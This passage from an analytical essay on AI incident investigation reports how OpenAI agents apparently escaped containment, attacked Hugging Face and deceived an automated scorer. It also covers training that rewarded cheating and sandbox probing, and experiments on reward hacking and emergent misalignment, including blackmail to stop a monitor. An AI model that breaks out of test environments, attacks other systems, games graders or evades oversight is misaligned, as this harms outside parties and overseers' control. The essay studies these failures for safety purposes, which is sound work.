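More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack, although they often recognised in their reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical. A few did not join; in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong copy of the report, one reader points to an agent that called the activity malicious in its reasoning and resolved to avoid it. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to work with other agents in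 some settings, so they may have treated messages on the board as instructions. The investigation's scope did not include testing this idea.

The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. Both reports found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, but that finding is based on the absence of written evidence, and the model that read most of the transcripts tended to interpret them charitably.

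### What training may have contributed

OpenAI searched past training runs for early forms of the behaviour, using the models' reasoning text and outputs, and found three.

The first was cheating, which became more common over the internal model's training runs. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

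Agents also learned to probe the systems around them when the expected tools didn't work. One agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no setting for the time. It took control of the underlying system, changed the time there, and received a reward. Such probing became more frequent over part of one training run.

The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about level during the run that OpenAI examined, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this behaviour spread to improvised channels.

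These explanations are plausible and fit the incident well, but a trend during training does not establish a cause. Agents may have cheated more because they were becoming more capable, or because more of the later tasks were faulty. Only a controlled training experiment without the rewarded shortcuts would test the explanations directly, and OpenAI reports no such experiment here or in the GPT-4o case.

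The internal model also stands out because OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent, and part of that training took place during the weeks when agents could reach the message board and the internet. The model's 95 per cent share of the attack does not by itself prove that it was more inclined to attack than Sol, because the share also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. Wijk and colleagues give only a total, in the tens of thousands.

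A later event suggests that the problem was not limited to one model. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, with different late-stage training, used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator control of the package server. That material made the task easier, so the event is weak evidence about the model's training. It also happened six days after the last date METR and Redwood could examine.

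### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI announced changes to containment, monitoring, training and incident response. The table sets them beside the causes that the two reports describe.

| Cause or contributing factor | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could get onto the internet through a shared server | Established by the logs | Removed the server from the research environment; tighter limits on outside connections; two separate layers of network isolation; virtual machines for risky code |
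| Supporting software had undiscovered weaknesses | Established | Regular automated attacks on OpenAI's own systems to find weaknesses first |
| OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning text focused on internal coding, not research runs | OpenAI's own statement | Monitoring wherever a model has tools, with staff on call day and night; more sensors on machines and networks |
| Staff saw warnings and let the tests continue | Dates established, reasons mostly not | Set triggers for escalation; clearer authority to stop a test; tools to shut tests down quickly |
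| Training rewarded cheating and probing | A trend, analysed by OpenAI alone | Rewards that discourage misconduct; fewer exploitable weaknesses in grading; thresholds for intervening in a run; more safety material early in training; wider behaviour tests |
| Habits of teamwork spread to improvised channels | OpenAI's belief, supported by a trend | Training and tests on messages from unverified sources |
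| Tests used minimal instructions, without the prompts and controls in OpenAI's products | Preliminary experiments by OpenAI | Conditions on prompts and review before affected models restart, with few details |
| Impossible tasks | Strong association, repeated in several settings | ExploitGym switched off; no general check announced |
| Long runs by a very persistent model | Association | The model and its derivatives shut down; no general limit announced |
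| Agents' false belief about the scorer | Reasoning text | None announced |

The most important gap in OpenAI's plan is its handling of impossible tasks. Such tasks preceded the behaviour in both May and July, and switching off one benchmark doesn't fix faulty tasks in other tests or in training. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training examples, but that the scale of training makes it difficult to catch them all. Its plan contains no new way of finding them. If agents keep getting tasks they can't complete, safety will depend on the other remedies working.

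Long runs are a harder case because OpenAI wants models that persist at complex work, and a test of a model's maximum ability has to give it time. A limit on run length would interfere with both, which may explain why OpenAI didn't announce one. The company also deliberately left off the filters that block hacking, since they would have hidden the abilities it was trying to measure.

The containment measures have the firmest basis, because agents that can't get out of the test environment can't attack another company, whatever they are trying to do. The only uncertainty is whether the new barriers will hold, and the rebuilt server of 6 July shows why they need testing.

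OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But on 27 June an alert reached people who correctly traced it to the agents and the message board, then advised against stopping. Better detection alone would not have changed that decision. OpenAI's new rule addresses it more directly by expecting responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is still unclear why the people who saw the earlier signs did not treat them as serious. OpenAI's report says only that the significance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, and that a separate review of its processes is continuing.

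OpenAI ran one experiment that resembles a counterfactual rerun. It measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym tests, first with the minimal instructions used in research and then with the system prompt and surrounding software of its products. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the product setup. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't separate their effects. OpenAI also doesn't name the model it tested. It had stopped using the main model involved in the attack by 25 July, so the result may come from a model that played little or no part in the attack. Like Uber in its simulation of the Tempe crash, OpenAI tested its own remedy on an event it already knew in detail.

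### METR's list of questions

In late July, before the inquiry began, METR published its own list of questions that such an investigation should answer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list, which covers both the behaviour and its origins.

| METR's question | Answer by 26 August |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Answered |
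| Under what conditions? | Mostly answered; OpenAI removed some of the context on training and use |
| What safeguards were active? | OpenAI describes them; METR and Redwood did not assess whether others would have worked |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Preliminary answer |
| Did agents try to deceive people? | Partly answered; the deception that the team found was mostly aimed at the automated scorer |
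| Did copies of the model work together? | Answered |
| Would they have done worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? | OpenAI's analysis only, with no controlled experiment |
| Did it emerge suddenly? | Partly, through OpenAI's charts of training |
| Will the remedies deal with the root causes? | Out of scope |

The outside inquiry therefore answered most of the questions about behaviour but none about root causes. It also didn't address whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The Medicare intrusion took place on 19 June, a week before the period the inquiry covered. OpenAI had known about the intrusion for at least two weeks when it published its technical report, but the report doesn't mention it.

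METR had also asked for the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. For the most thorough investigations, it wanted experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes. The team got nearly complete transcripts and the interviews. It could run Sol but not the main model, and its remit did not cover training. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

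### Arguments over the inquiry's terms

Jackson and Ford, writing in the newsletter Transformer, credit OpenAI for bringing in respected outsiders but argue that the arrangement was plainly inadequate. The three investigators had six days and relied so heavily on AI analysis that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". OpenAI, whose models had escaped, chose the investigators, decided what they saw and will decide what to do about the findings. Cotra, one of the investigators, agreed that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering for such investigations.

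Several commenters on LessWrong went further, and one argued that nobody should call the report independent because OpenAI could remove material and refuse to invite METR next time. The commenter praised the researchers' work and wanted them to have the kind of access the NTSB has. Others replied that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data, and that a limited outside report was much better than the company's account alone.

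Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate, and they write that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They still stand by their claims and conclusions, and describe the inquiry as a strong precedent for similar investigations.

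That admission calls for more caution about the report's tone than about its facts. Message counts, dates and the order of events are hard to soften, and records from OpenAI and Hugging Face support much of the sequence. The account of motives depends more on judgement, although the outsiders contradicted OpenAI's version and OpenAI let them publish their disagreement. The criticism of scope matters most for training, where the terms kept outsiders from examining the evidence.

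The inquiry had the advantage of speed, taking four weeks from agreement to publication, compared with twenty months for the NTSB's Tempe investigation. A second, slower investigation could still examine what the first left out. OpenAI has kept the internal model in restricted storage, so it could let investigators rerun the tests without the impossible tasks to see whether the agents still try to get out.

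## How missing causes affect the choice of intervention

OpenAI announced its remedies for the Hugging Face attack before anyone had run the experiments that could show which causes mattered most. Most organisations have to choose an intervention without such evidence, because the harm may continue while they wait and a full investigation may never happen.

Not knowing what caused an AI incident can distort an organisation's choice of intervention in four ways. The organisation may fix the visible symptom, pay for an intervention aimed at the wrong cause, favour measures that work whatever the cause, or be unable to tell whether its fix worked. Documented cases illustrate most of these effects. Spending on the wrong cause is the hardest to document, because identifying it requires knowing the actual cause.

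### Fixing the visible symptom

In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. Such a pass is a near miss if it injures nobody. The videos showed the violations, but not what in Waymo's software caused them.

On 5 November 2025, Waymo assured the Austin school district that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district then counted five more violations, according to a letter in the files of NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. In one, a car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

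In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* quotes the official who provided the buses as saying that "another two or three violations" followed. Waymo also announced a recall, which for a driverless car can mean just a software update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its recent fixes were enough to improve safety.

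The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but the NTSB lists further incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026. By the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, the district had documented 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026). The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported that Waymo was still working with the district on tests to better understand the lighting on stop arms, the signs that swing out from a bus when it stops. Ideally, a company would have that information before choosing a repair.

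Waymo may have known part of the cause in November. It could have fixed one of several faults, fixed the right fault badly, or fixed something that wasn't responsible. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it described the January incidents, so its account doesn't show which of these happened. The repeated violations show only that Waymo's updates had not removed every cause.

OpenAI eventually traced the cause of a harmless fault in ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, this did not look especially alarming at the time. GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and a new analysis found that the words were especially common in answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality.

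OpenAI had rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures while training one of ChatGPT's personalities, and the habit spread to the others. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can reinforce a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse the model's answers as training material. Andy Berman, the head of a software company, summarised the fix as a system prompt that told the model never to talk about goblins. If that were the only fix, it would suppress the word wherever the prompt applied, but the next model could learn the same habit if it were trained with the same reward.

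Training could spread a dangerous habit in the same way it spread the harmless habit of mentioning goblins. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its training runs and found rewards for cheating and probing. A filter that blocked one form of cheating would leave those rewards in place.

Treating a symptom first is often sensible, as when OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt before restoring the earlier model. But it is a mistake to stop after the quick fix just because the symptom has disappeared.

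### Paying for the wrong intervention

An invented example shows how much a missing cause can cost. Suppose a company's agents cause 100 incidents a year, each with one of two causes. Either training has taught the agent to take harmful shortcuts, or the agent has permissions that it doesn't need for its task. The company doesn't know how the incidents divide between these causes, but considers two possibilities equally likely:

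- Mostly training: training causes 70 incidents and excess permissions cause 30.
- Mostly permissions: training causes 20 incidents and excess permissions cause 80.

The company can afford only one intervention. Retraining the model would stop 80 per cent of the incidents caused by training, and restricting permissions would stop 80 per cent of those caused by excess permissions.

| Intervention | Incidents averted if mostly training | Incidents averted if mostly permissions | Average |
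|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | 0.8 × 70 = 56 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 36 |
| Restrict permissions | 0.8 × 30 = 24 | 0.8 × 80 = 64 | 44 |

Without causal data, the best choice is to restrict permissions, which averts 44 incidents a year on average. If the company knew the true division of causes, it would retrain when training caused most incidents and restrict permissions when permissions did. It would then avert (56 + 64) / 2 = 60 on average. Decision theorists call the difference of 16 incidents a year the expected value of perfect information.

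All of that gain comes from the possibility that training is the main cause. In that case, the uninformed company would restrict permissions and avert 24 incidents instead of the 56 it could have averted. If permissions are the main cause, the company would make the right choice anyway, and an investigation would only confirm it.

Real investigations make mistakes, so suppose this one identifies the main cause correctly 75 per cent of the time, whichever it is. If it points to training, retraining averts 0.75 × 56 + 0.25 × 16 = 46 incidents on average, compared with 34 for restricting permissions. If it points to permissions, restricting them averts 0.75 × 64 + 0.25 × 24 = 54. The two findings are equally likely, so the company averts 50 incidents on average.

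The investigation therefore allows the company to avert 6 more incidents than the 44. This is well under half of what certain knowledge would add, even though the investigation is right three times out of four. Its errors matter because a company that retrains its model when permissions are the main problem averts 16 incidents instead of 64. If the investigation were right less than 60 per cent of the time, it would add nothing, because the company would do better to restrict permissions whatever the investigators found.

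The result assumes, for simplicity, that the company can't make both interventions and that each incident has a single cause. If the company could do both, it would avert 80 incidents in either case and wouldn't need to know which cause was more common. Incidents can also have several causes. In the fault tree for the Tempe collision, removing any one failure from a set was enough to prevent the collision. If an incident requires both a badly trained model and excess permissions, either intervention could stop it, so a wrong choice matters less.

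A company or regulator might try to save the cost of an investigation by counting causes in public reports. This can be worse than having no data. Suppose training is the main cause, but incidents from excess permissions are three times as likely to be reported. That would be plausible if a deleted database has an owner who complains, while a shortcut that spoils an analysis goes unnoticed. The share of permission incidents among the reports is then

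(3 × 30) / (3 × 30 + 1 × 70) = 90 / 160 ≈ 56 per cent

Excess permissions cause only 30 per cent of the incidents but account for a majority of the reports. A regulator who relied on the reports would have companies restrict permissions, averting 24 incidents instead of 56. A larger sample wouldn't help, because excess permissions would still account for about 56 per cent of a thousand reports with the same bias. An analyst who knew that incidents caused by excess permissions were three times as likely to be reported as the others could correct for the bias, but estimating that ratio requires some count of the unreported incidents. The calculation also assumes that every report gives the right cause, but few entries in public databases establish the cause.

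Aviation has the same problem with voluntary reports. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the Aviation Safety Reporting System states that its reports can't be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend. For AI, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* argues that underreporting is so widespread that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. A lower bound can show that a problem is large enough to deserve attention, but it doesn't help a company choose between retraining and restricting permissions, because that choice depends on each cause's share of the total.

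Nobody has directly measured how much safety spending goes to the wrong causes. The closest evidence comes from *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which compares the risks that developers list with the harms that journalists report. It draws on 461,181 model cards, the pages where developers describe their models on Hugging Face. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and about 85 per cent of those sections contained nothing substantive, mostly because the developer had left the template unfilled. The 9,668 cards with substantive risk sections mentioned risks 37,401 times.

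The language model GPT-4o sorted these mentions into seven categories and did the same for 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025.

| Category | Share of risks listed by developers | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
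| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Malicious use is the most underestimated category, and most of its recorded incidents are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Researchers anticipated it better than developers did. It made up 17 per cent of the 967 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on 43 published frameworks. Researchers also gave much more attention than developers to socioeconomic and environmental harm, which made up 18 per cent of the repository's risks.

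The comparison covers types of harm, not their causes, so it can't show that developers should move money from bias to fraud. A scam might succeed because a model lacks a safeguard, because a social network doesn't check advertisers, or because a bank approves an unusual transfer. The study also measures what developers write on model cards, not what they spend. Much of that text is copied: Rao and colleagues found only 2,863 distinct risks among the 37,401 mentions.

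The recorded incidents may also be unrepresentative, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. They consider researchers' attention to socioeconomic harm forward-looking, because such harm develops slowly and is less likely to make the news. Fraud may be overrepresented, since news outlets are more likely to report on a victim who has lost money to a deepfake. The gap between 4 and 22 per cent could therefore reflect a blind spot among developers, a bias in news coverage, or both.

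### Favouring measures that work whatever the cause

A general safeguard lets an organisation act without determining the cause of an incident. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5.20 to 9.30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. This would have prevented the cars from passing a school bus during those hours, whatever was wrong with the software. But Waymo would have lost just over eight hours of service a day, and it refused the request.

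*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that Air Canada suspended its chatbot completely after having to honour a refund policy the chatbot had invented, although the refund cost only US$482, plus legal costs. Suspension prevents the chatbot from inventing another policy, whether the fault was in the model, the documents it consulted or the instructions it received, but also prevents it from answering customers' questions.

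Published lists of safety measures have tended to omit responses like these. Popchanovska and colleagues compared an MIT classification of 831 measures from 13 existing frameworks with what organisations had done after real incidents. They gathered 9,705 news articles from the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and used the GPT-5-mini language model to extract any responses they mentioned. They found responses in 6,893 articles and assigned 23,994 labels in total.

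About 40 per cent of those labels belonged to nine subcategories that Popchanovska and colleagues had to add to the MIT classification. Two cover withdrawing a system or feature and limiting where people may use it. Others cover lawsuits, regulation, compensation, exclusion from a market, and denial, in which an organisation rejects responsibility or disputes that any harm occurred. Another covers investigation, including root cause analysis.

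The study can't show how often missing causes led to a general safeguard. Several articles may cover one incident, and an organisation may withdraw a product for reasons unrelated to uncertainty, such as bad publicity. The new subcategories also include responses with very different effects, such as withdrawing a product, which prevents further harm from it, and denying responsibility, which doesn't.

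The view that uncertainty favours general safeguards therefore rests mainly on argument, though the argument is strong. OpenAI's containment measures after the Hugging Face attack rest on the same reasoning. Hazard analysis, which looks for dangerous conditions before an incident, can also identify safeguards that don't depend on knowing what caused a past one.

Suppose the invented company has a third option, isolating its agents from live systems, which would stop half of all incidents whatever their cause. It can still afford only one intervention.

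| What the company knows | Averted without the safeguard as an option | Averted with it as an option |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the main cause | 44 | 50 |
| The finding of an investigation that is right 75% of the time | 50 | 52 |
| The main cause, with certainty | 60 | 60 |

If the company doesn't know the main cause, its best choice is now the safeguard, which averts 50 incidents. If it knows the cause for certain, it still averts an average of 60, because retraining averts 56 when training is the main cause and restricting permissions averts 64 when permissions are, both more than the safeguard. Knowing the cause now averts only 10 additional incidents, down from 16, because the company can avert 50 without that knowledge instead of 44.

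The imperfect investigation loses more of its value, falling from 6 incidents to 2, because only one of its two possible findings now improves the company's decision. If the investigation points to training, retraining averts 46 incidents on average, so the company would do better to install the safeguard, which averts 50. If it points to permissions, restricting them averts 54, or 4 more than the safeguard. That finding comes up half the time, so the average gain is 2.

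An investigation would have to be right more than 85 per cent of the time to justify retraining over the safeguard, and more than 65 per cent of the time to justify restricting permissions over it. The threshold for restricting permissions is lower because there are more permission incidents to avert when permissions are the main cause than there are training incidents when training is the main cause.

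The example gives some support to doubts about the value of better root cause data. If an investigation costs as much as preventing four incidents is worth, the company should pay for it when its only options are retraining and restricting permissions, but not when it can also install the safeguard. If the safeguard stopped at least 64 per cent of incidents, even knowing the cause for certain would not improve the company's choice.

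With the same numbers, and with the safeguard available, raising the accuracy of investigations from 75 to 95 per cent increases the gain from 2 incidents to 8. A company that receives vague findings may reasonably conclude that investigations aren't worth the money, even though a more thorough one would be.

The example also leaves out some benefits of knowing the cause. It covers only one company's incidents for one year, but a finding about a widely used model could help every company that deploys it, for as long as the fault persists. The example also assumes that the safeguard will keep stopping half of all incidents. A safeguard that leaves the cause in place has to withstand any further problems the cause produces, and OpenAI's rebuilt server failed to do so.

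### Telling whether a fix worked

An organisation doesn't need to know the cause to count incidents before and after a fix. The difficulty is that serious incidents are rare. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's data twice a year on average, at random times, and the company introduces a fix that does nothing. The probability of seeing no deletions in the next six months is

e^(−2 × 0.5) = e^(−1) ≈ 37 per cent

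The company would have more than a one-in-three chance of going six months without an incident by luck, and it might well credit the fix. It would have to wait about 18 months for the probability of an incident-free record by luck to fall to 5 per cent. The developer may well have replaced the model by then, and the new model could have different faults.

The comparison is even less reliable because companies tend to act after a cluster of incidents. A cluster is often partly bad luck, so the count would probably fall even if they did nothing. The number of users may also change, or people may become more willing to report incidents. And when a company changes the model, its permissions and its monitoring together, it can't tell from a lower count which change helped.

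Austin's school buses offered a better test of a fix than most settings, because their cameras recorded violations whether or not anyone complained. When violations continued after the recall, the district could tell that the problem remained. But it couldn't tell from 23 violations whether the updates had made Waymo's cars any safer. For that, it needed to know how many times the cars met a stopped bus before and after each update. A fix that halved the risk per encounter could leave the count unchanged if the number of encounters doubled.

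A company that knows the cause of an incident can measure something that happens more often than the final harm. If excess permissions let agents delete data, the company can remove the permission and count the attempts that the system blocks. An agent might try fifty times for every deletion that would have done damage, so the company could have useful evidence within weeks. If the company suspects a particular reward in training, it can check whether the rewarded habit becomes less common in the next model. Like rerunning an incident with one condition changed, these checks test the proposed cause directly.

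People outside the company can do this only if they know what it changed and why. Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have marked reports that contain an official response from the developer or deployer. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined these marked reports in a copy of the database downloaded on 10 March 2025, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had marked 163 of the reports, covering only 48 incidents.

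Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports marked as official responses and found that only five met the database's own definition. (One passage in the paper gives the total as 64, but 163 matches its statement that 97 per cent failed the definition.) Some of the others quoted a company spokesperson who, in answering a journalist, often blamed a customer or supplier. Others described how victims, schools or legislators had reacted.

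The official responses included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages within a day of its launch. Another came from a company whose security robot had hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre, and a third from Google after its Gemini chatbot produced historically inaccurate images. Richards and colleagues report that all the official responses expressed an intention to learn and improve, but none explained what the company was learning or would do differently. Readers therefore had no specific change they could check.

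Knowing the developer didn't make a response more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in about 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those marked as having a response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4 per cent of the database but 29 per cent of the incidents with responses. Other people responded in these cases because there was no company to do so.

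Richards and colleagues aimed to study responsibility, not whether repairs worked, and they warn that the database isn't representative. Its reports are almost all in English, and journalists favour surprising or controversial events. The editors may also have missed some official responses. Even so, five is very few for 962 incidents, and missing records are unlikely to explain all of the gap.

The download also predates OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face attack, which describe suspected causes and specific changes in enough detail to give outsiders something to test. Popchanovska and colleagues collected many more responses, but their data can't show whether repairs worked, because news articles usually report what an organisation announced, and the study doesn't measure whether incidents became less frequent afterwards.

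## Other evidence for choosing interventions, and the limits of root cause analysis

Designers who don't know why past incidents happened can still work out how a system might cause harm, or test a suspected cause by experiment. Neither method requires incident logs, so people who can't obtain them can use both. Some critics argue that root cause analysis is a poor guide to safety even when investigators have plenty of evidence.

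### Looking for hazards in advance

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. In any organisation, people, teams, programs and AI agents give commands to one another and receive feedback. A missing, wrong or late command can lead to harm even if every part of the system works as designed. Fault trees, by contrast, usually trace harm to something that failed.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a scenario that other researchers had sketched. An AI company lets an agent run research experiments that involve secret code, without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. A weaker model and a human auditor check the agent's work, and a group of developers known as the blue team maintains the safeguards. The analysis has four stages:

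1. Losses and hazards. The analyst lists the outcomes that the people involved want to avoid, such as the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions around it are at their worst. Here one hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint, that the agent must not do so.
2. Control structure. The analyst draws a diagram of who commands what and what feedback they get. One of the commands in it is the blue team's power to shut the agent down.
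3. Unsafe control actions. For every command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if nobody gives it, if someone gives it when they shouldn't, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or too short a time. One answer for the shutdown command is that the blue team delays it after the agent has tried to send code out.
4. Loss scenarios. The analyst asks why that would happen. In Mylius's scenario, the blue team notices the attempt but puts off the shutdown because the company is under competitive pressure to finish its research. The team believes that closer monitoring will be enough, security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers, and the people who decide underestimate the damage a leak would do.

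Without waiting for a leak, a company could act on this scenario by giving security staff the authority to stop the agent.

Less than ten months after Mylius finished this analysis, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to agents that were passing messages through a shared server, and advised that the test could continue. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. A company could therefore have planned for a late shutdown without an incident to learn from. But STPA can't show why OpenAI's staff let the test continue, or whether competitive pressure played a part.

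STPA also produces far more possibilities than a company can deal with at once. Mylius identified at least 24 commands. With four questions about each, that makes at least 96 questions, and a single unsafe action can have several scenarios. STPA is qualitative, so it doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. Mylius suggests starting with the most serious losses and examining only the commands that could lead to them.

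The best evidence that STPA prevents incidents comes from a pilot at Google. According to Mylius, two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That estimate is a judgement about what would have happened, and one of the two people who reported it had co-written the method's handbook. Mylius's own analysis concerned an imaginary company, and he recommends a trial on a real AI system with information from its developers.

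Nobody can check before deployment that a hazard analysis has found every hazard. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that new kinds of failure become known only through incidents, often years after the design decisions that allowed them. Analysts therefore need incident records to find out what they overlooked, but these records are mostly closed to outsiders. As a result, hazard analysis can only partly make up for the missing data on causes.

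Mylius hopes that language models will do more of the work of hazard analysis. Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. Omissions may be harder to fix than mistakes, because an engineer who starts from a model's list tends to check what is on it and spend less time looking for what isn't. Siddique infers this from research on how people use automated systems and has not measured it in hazard analysis. Engineers can guard against it with little effort by writing their own list before they look at the model's.

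### Changing a suspected cause in training

A controlled training experiment tests a suspected cause directly. Researchers train copies of a model in the same way except for that cause, then compare how the copies behave.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment of this kind on reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the experiment and repeats part of it. Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with loopholes that let a model earn the reward by cheating. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in situations unrelated to coding. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model in one narrow fault leads to many kinds of misbehaviour.

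Of the interventions that Anthropic compared, inoculation prompting prevented the wider misbehaviour most reliably. The developer adds an instruction during training that describes cheating as acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but a well-behaved assistant given that instruction might cheat too, which may be why the habit doesn't spread to other behaviour.

Jose and Stastny ran their version on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download. They took 103 coding problems, made the test cases wrong, and added hints to the prompt about two ways to cheat. The model could end the program before any test ran, or recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same problems with the loopholes closed. They then scored every copy on ten measures of misalignment. In one test, the model could blackmail someone to stop the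 company from installing a system to monitor the model.

Misalignment rose clearly only in runs where the model learned to cheat. With an inoculation prompt, models still cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that never cheated.

Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection in advance, for training that a developer doesn't control. Before the coding tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find loopholes. The documents worked by every check on what the model said, since it described reward hacking favourably and held to that view when challenged. After the coding tasks, however, it was more misaligned than unprotected models. Its four runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five unprotected runs.

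The two ranges don't overlap. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only one puts the four highest scores together. If the documents made no difference, chance would produce that result with probability

1 / 126 ≈ 0.8 per cent

The result is solid for this model and these tasks, but Jose and Stastny tested no others. Some of the difference existed before the coding tasks began, because the documents alone raised the score on the blackmail test. The evidence for inoculation prompting is also mixed. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that an earlier replication with other models found no measurable benefit from it.

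A second follow-up, *Conditional misalignment*, casts doubt on the tests themselves. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on data known to cause emergent misalignment, such as code with undisclosed security flaws. They applied three proposed remedies, then questioned the models in the usual way and again with prompts that resembled the training data.

| Intervention | Study | Result on ordinary tests | What remained |
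|---|---|---|---|
| Close the loopholes before training | Jose and Stastny | No rise from cheating | The developer has to find every loophole |
| Inoculation prompt during reinforcement learning | Jose and Stastny | About the same as models that never cheated | The model still cheats on coding tasks |
| Documents approving of cheating, before reinforcement learning | Jose and Stastny | More misaligned than with no intervention | A model that sounds as if the intervention worked |
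| Harmless examples mixed with flawed code | Dubiński and colleagues | Under 0.4% misaligned answers from GPT-4o | 22.3% when the prompt asked for a code-like format and a fifth of the data was flawed |
| Harmless examples after flawed code | Dubiński and colleagues | Models could appear aligned | Misaligned answers to code-like prompts, even after 10,000 harmless examples |
| Inoculation prompt during training on fixed examples | Dubiński and colleagues | Misalignment prevented | Prompts of similar form brought it back, including some with the opposite meaning |

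One of the study's data sets consisted of recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. GPT-4o trained on this data gave no misaligned answers to a general question about being bored on a road trip, but when the question mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. A developer who tested only general questions would have concluded that the harmless recipes had solved the problem.

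Dubiński and colleagues ran small-scale experiments with artificial data. They found less hidden misalignment when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning. Both conditions are closer to how developers train their most capable models. They still consider the interventions worth using, because misalignment was usually rarer with them, even when a prompt triggered it.

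### From an experiment to one incident

An experiment can show that a cause is capable of producing a behaviour. It can't show that the cause produced a particular incident. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model with rewards for cheating and another without them. The first attacks outside systems in 6 per cent of test runs and the second in 2 per cent. The share of the first copy's attacks that exceeds what the second would have produced is

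(6 − 2) / 6 ≈ 67 per cent

That is a good reason to remove the rewards. But if the first copy attacks a real company, nobody can tell from these figures whether the attack is one of the extra two-thirds or would have happened anyway, and the logs could be identical in either case.

The same limit applies to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found that it had rewarded cheating during training, and the experiments on reward hacking make it more plausible that those rewards contributed. As in the Bayes' rule calculation for Tempe, the experiments change the prior odds but don't replace evidence from the incident. Jose and Stastny's experiment used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much older and weaker model than the one behind most of the attack, and blackmail in a fictional office is a different act from breaking into a company. OpenAI had also trained its model to be persistent and to work with other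 agents. The experiment included neither condition and didn't compare solvable tasks with impossible ones.

### Failures with many causes

Richard Cook, Sidney Dekker and Nancy Leveson have all argued against the idea that an accident in a complex system has a single root cause. In their view, several conditions combine to produce the accident, and an investigator who calls one of them the root cause is naming the point where the investigation stopped.

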